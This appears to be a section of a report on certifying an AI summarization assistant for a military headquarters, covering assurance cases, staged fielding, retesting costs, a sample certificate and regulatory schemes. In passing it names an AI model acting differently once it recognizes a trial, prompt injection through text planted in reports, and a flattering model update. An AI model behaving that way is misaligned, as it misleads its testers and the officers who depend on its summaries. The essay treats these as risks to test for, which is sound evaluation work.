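An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is fit for its purpose. Its writers start with the main claim and divide it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. The Department of Defense recommends listing "defeaters", reasons a claim might be false despite the evidence.

Suppose the main claim is that the assistant's error rate in use will stay below 1%. Part of the case might look like this, with invented evidence:

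| Smaller claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The test reports resemble the real ones | Random draw from six months of reports | A crisis changes the reports |
| Checkers recognize serious errors | They found 98 of 100 planted errors | Real errors are harder to notice |
| The assistant behaves in use as it did in tests | Similar error rate in 1,200 summaries from trial use | The model recognized the trial |
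| The installed version is the one that was tested | Matching version records | The vendor changes something without notice |

The main claim needs all four to be true. If the certifier is 95% sure of each, the doubts could add up to 20%, leaving only 80% confidence in the conclusion. If the four are independent, the result is hardly better:

0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81

A certificate can therefore include a precise 95% statistical bound even when the certifier is much less than 95% sure that the bound will hold in use. The Department of Defense lists calculating overall confidence among the method's difficulties, because much of the calculation rests on judgement.

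The method doesn't require an explanation of the model, and the guidebook recommends it for systems with black-box parts. But it does show where the lack of an explanation matters most, which in this case is the third claim. The certifier can't use knowledge of how the model works to rule out that it will behave differently in use than in tests.

### Fielding in stages

In their 2020 roadmap, Porter and colleagues suggest a way to certify systems that are too dangerous to test live and too difficult to simulate. Their example is a robot that replaces a brain surgeon. Hospitals already face this problem with human surgeons, so they start trainees on low-risk tasks under close supervision. During a difficult operation, an experienced doctor may ask a trainee what he would do next without letting him do it. As trainees show good judgement, they get riskier tasks and less supervision.

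Porter and colleagues propose the same for machines. The armed forces would approve a finished system for its least risky useful task only. While doing that task, the system would also record what it would have done with its unapproved abilities. Testers would use these "shadow" decisions to judge whether it was ready for the next stage. For the headquarters assistant, the stages might be:

1. The assistant summarizes reports, and an officer compares every summary with its source.
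2. Officers check only a sample of the summaries. The assistant also drafts transport plans, which the staff can't see until they have finished their own.
3. The staff may start from the assistant's draft plans, but an officer has to approve each one.

Shadow trials use real work without exposing anyone to the results, but they can be slow. If the headquarters makes two transport plans a night, 300 shadow plans take 150 nights, and even if none of them failed, the upper bound on the failure rate would still be 1 in 100. Because nobody carries out the shadow plans, experts also have to judge whether the trucks would have got through.

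The comparison with trainee doctors is also imperfect, because a model's success at one task is weaker evidence of its other abilities than a person's success would be. The decision to allow draft plans should therefore depend on the shadow plans themselves.

All this requires good records. Porter and colleagues want systems to record their own inputs and outputs automatically, because people's descriptions are too coarse. Two reports that an officer would describe in the same words may be very different inputs for the model. The headquarters should keep the exact text of each report, the instructions, the version, the summary and the monitor's result. It must also protect these records, because an enemy might read them to learn how to mislead the assistant, or alter them to corrupt later tests.

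Other users of AI have similar problems. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* describes a workshop that NIST, the American standards agency, held for more than 400 participants. Investigators find it hard to reproduce an incident because AI systems may produce different outputs under similar conditions. The workshop's recommendations included preserving evidence better, and the report stresses the need for detailed records of the models, data sources and outside suppliers that an organization depends on.

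### When the certificate lapses

A certificate describes the system that testers examined, so it should state which changes end it.

| Change | What testers have to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model version | Everything |
| New harness or instructions | Accuracy and attack trials, and capability tests if the harness could make the model more capable |
| New tool | Capability and attack tests, and accuracy trials if the tool affects summaries |
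| New group of users | A trial with those users, who may notice fewer errors |
| Newly published attack | Attack tests with that attack and close variants |

Some changes need less testing. In the September guidebook, the Department of Defense recommends separating critical software from the rest, so that testers can check minor changes quickly. A new colour scheme for the assistant's screen shouldn't require testing on another 3,000 summaries, provided it can't affect the model or hide the monitor's warnings.

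A missile usually keeps the same design for years, and the armed forces control when it changes. Even at an assumed $1 million per firing, the 27 firings in the earlier example would be a one-time cost of $27 million for a design that might serve for decades. A commercial vendor may update its AI model at any time and stop supporting the old version. OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering GPT-4o update within days of releasing it. Ten full-time checkers would need two and a half weeks to examine 3,000 summaries at 20 minutes each, so OpenAI would have withdrawn the update before they finished.

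The full set of trials for the assistant might take this long:

| Work | Hours |
|---|---|
| Two people check 3,000 summaries for ten minutes each | 1,000 |
| Officers summarize the 450 reports sent to them, and two people check the results | 300 |
| Five testers attack the assistant for 40 hours each | 200 |
| Two testers look for dangerous abilities for three weeks | 240 |
| **Total** | **1,740** |

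That is about a year's work for one person, or $174,000 at an assumed $100 an hour. If the vendor updates the model every month, one headquarters needs about twelve people and $2.1 million a year to keep a single task certified. Headquarters that use the same version and harness could share the last two kinds of test, but each would still need to test the assistant on its own reports.

A shorter accuracy trial for each update would be cheaper, but a new version that is as good as the old one would be more likely to fail it. Suppose a new version passes only if the 95% upper bound on its error rate is no higher than the commander's 1% limit. The table shows how often a version with the same true error rate as the old one, 0.35%, would pass.

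| Summaries checked | Most errors allowed | Chance that an equally good version passes | Hours of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 47% | 167 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 72% | 333 |
| 2,550 | 17 | over 99% | 850 |

With 500 summaries, the headquarters would reject about half of the updates that were just as good as the old version. If it relaxed the rule, it would accept more of these updates, but also more bad ones. Porter and colleagues see "no clear path forward" to retesting after changes thoroughly, cheaply and quickly.

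The headquarters could instead pay the vendor to keep one version unchanged for a year. This reduces testing but also delays improvements and repairs, including protection against new attacks. The vendor would have to promise to report any change, and the headquarters should also check for changes itself. For systems that keep learning, Porter and colleagues suggest that units run simple tests often and experts run more detailed ones less often. The night staff could have the assistant summarize the same 200 reports each week and use a program to check the summaries for known weight limits. A sudden drop in the score would suggest that something had changed, even if the version number was the same.

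### A sample certificate

The numbers and details in the following one-page certificate for the headquarters assistant are all invented. The right-hand column shows which of the operator's three questions each line helps to answer: how often the assistant will fail, under which conditions, and whether it has failed in this case.

| Line | Content | Question |
|---|---|---|
| System | Version 4, with fixed model, instructions and monitor; no tools, memory or network connection | Which conditions |
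| Domain | Summaries of English logistics reports of up to ten pages from the headquarters' own units | Which conditions |
| Users | 24 trained night officers with personal logins | Which conditions |
| Failure | Any error or omission that could change the commander's decision | How often |
| Trials | 3,000 reports drawn at random from six months of traffic; 9 serious errors in the 2,550 summaries that the monitor let through | How often |
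| Bound | Estimated error rate 0.35%; 95% upper bound 0.62%; commander's limit 1% | How often |
| Weak spots | 3 errors in 1,950 consistent reports; 6 errors in 600 contradictory ones | Which conditions |
| Warnings | Monitor flags 15% of reports and caught 21 of 30 errors | This case |
| Elicitation effort | 240 hours with the strongest harness available; broke into 3 of 20 practice computers, with the score still rising | Which conditions |
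| Attack effort | Five testers planted text in reports for up to 40 hours each; four succeeded, the fastest after 6 hours | Which conditions |
| Exclusions | Plans, translations, questions, captured documents and allied reports; no vehicle may move on the basis of a summary alone | Which conditions |
| Monitoring | One person checks 50 random summaries a week; four serious errors within four weeks suspend the certificate | How often |
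| Expiry | After 12 months, or on any change listed in the lapse table; suspended while more than 35% of the reports let through are contradictory | Which conditions |

The 35% limit comes from the two kinds of report under "weak spots". The upper bounds on their error rates are 0.40% for consistent reports and 1.97% for contradictory ones. If 35% are contradictory, a cautious estimate of the overall rate is:

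0.65 × 0.40% + 0.35 × 1.97% = 0.95%

That is just under the commander's limit. In a crisis the share could easily be higher, so the headquarters might lose its certificate when it has the most reports to read. The commander could still use the assistant, but officers would have to check every summary against its source.

The weekly check is slow to detect a rise in errors. If the error rate suddenly rose to 3%, the chance of finding at least four serious errors among 200 summaries in the next four weeks would be about 85%. By then the assistant, which handles 34 reports a night, would have made nearly 30 serious errors. Checking more summaries would shorten the delay. If the rate stayed at the original 0.35%, though, the rule would raise a false alarm and suspend the certificate in fewer than 1% of four-week periods.

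Only the "warnings" line helps an officer judge an individual summary, and it doesn't help much. About 1 in 21 flagged reports would have led to a serious error, compared with about 1 in 283 unflagged ones. An officer who sees no flag has good reason to think the summary is sound, but 9 of the 30 errors came from unflagged reports.

The certifier can sign despite the bad results for elicitation and attack effort, because the missing network connection and the exclusions limit the damage.

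### Users who go beyond the list

One objection is that officers won't keep to the listed uses. Doctors often prescribe medicines for conditions the regulator never considered, and aircrews found a way to use the GBU-12 bomb against moving vehicles. An officer who has seen 500 good summaries will want the assistant to write a plan, even if the certificate excludes planning.

The headquarters can prevent much of this through the design of the software. The officer could see a list of incoming reports with a button marked "Summarize" instead of a chat window. The software would send the chosen report to the model with fixed instructions and reject reports that are too long or in the wrong language. Only people with the right training could log in. The Department of Defense likewise suggests training users or restricting who can use the system, because people differ in how much they trust AI.

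Such restrictions work better than a written rule, and they make the test sample more representative, since officers can't invent new kinds of request. But the reports are still open-ended text, so instructions hidden in one could make the model do something else.

Software also can't control what officers do with a summary. Someone might plan a convoy from forty certified summaries without opening any of the reports, even though the certificate covers only the summaries. If the assistant refuses to compare two plans, an officer may paste them into a general chatbot on GenAI.mil. The headquarters would then be using an untested tool for everything except the one task its assistant was well tested for. It should find out how much work goes to each tool before claiming that the certificate has made its staff safer.

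### What existing schemes ask for

None of the main public schemes in late 2026 would produce a certificate like this one.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI dates from July 2025. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and the European Commission was due to begin enforcing the Act's rules for these models in August 2026. For the most advanced models, the code asks developers to test for severe risks, justify their decision to release the model, and describe foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The last requirement resembles the certificate's lapse clause. The code requires information about how a developer built and tested a model, but not an explanation of what causes its outputs. The AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes.

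In the United States, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft guide, AI 800-2, in January 2026. The guide covers how to choose and run benchmarks and how to analyse and report the results. It is voluntary and is mainly about measuring what a model can do. Comments closed on 31 March, and no final version is known. Researchers at Princeton University responded that accuracy is not enough and asked NIST to make reliability a main objective as well.

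Recent NIST publications would help with particular lines of the certificate. AI 800-3, published in February, tests a statistical method on 22 language models and three benchmarks. The method estimates how accurate a model would be on questions beyond those in the test, how uncertain that estimate is, and which questions are hard. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) is a draft method for designing tests around an organization's own goals, which is closer to what the headquarters needs than a general benchmark. Comments on it closed in October. NIST opened another draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), for comment on 24 November. Uplift is the help that a model gives people beyond what they already know. "SI" stands for super intelligence, a term that also appears in the new name of the NIST centre responsible, according to FedScoop's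 *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

An international network of government AI institutes published practices for automated tests in July (NAAIMES, 2026). The practices do not cover attacks on safeguards, tests of agents or the interpretation of results. A certifier would need help with at least attacks on safeguards and interpreting results.

Illinois has gone further than voluntary guidance by becoming the first American state to require independent audits of leading AI developers. Its governor signed the requirement into law as Senate Bill 315 in early July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the audit rule applies to frontier-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The law takes effect on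 1 January 2027, and the audits become compulsory a year later. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The auditors will check whether a company complies with the law, not whether its model summarizes reports accurately. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists the main duties, which include publishing a plan for handling catastrophic risks and reporting before the release of any new or substantially modified frontier model, but not explaining the model's outputs. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) still describes independent verification as a significant addition to earlier laws, which relied mostly on what developers disclosed about themselves. If the auditors examine the vendor's promises about updates and incidents, a certifier might use the audits as evidence that the vendor keeps them.

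The Defense Innovation Unit's call for a test harness is the closest to the headquarters' problem. As Peck reports, the unit wants to test new models as they appear, on benchmarks made for particular missions. The harness should compare people working alone, AI working alone, and the two together, and give decision-makers results they can understand and act on. It must work with any developer's AI and favour no vendor or type of model. It will probably have to rely mainly on inputs and outputs, since vendors differ in how much access they allow to their models' internals. Proposals were due on 24 March 2026, and the unit may since have chosen a supplier. Somebody will still have to decide which uses the test results support.

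| Scheme | Status in late 2026 | What it mainly examines | Explanation of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | In use, voluntary | Severe risks and the developer's handling of them | Not required |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Draft, voluntary | Quality of benchmark tests | Not required |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed; audits from 2028 | The developer's compliance with the law | Not among the main duties |
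| Defense Innovation Unit harness | Call closed in March | Performance of models and human-AI teams on missions | Not among the reported requirements |

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons calls for technologies that personnel can audit and explain, but it doesn't cover the assistant, so the headquarters could issue its certificate without meeting that requirement.
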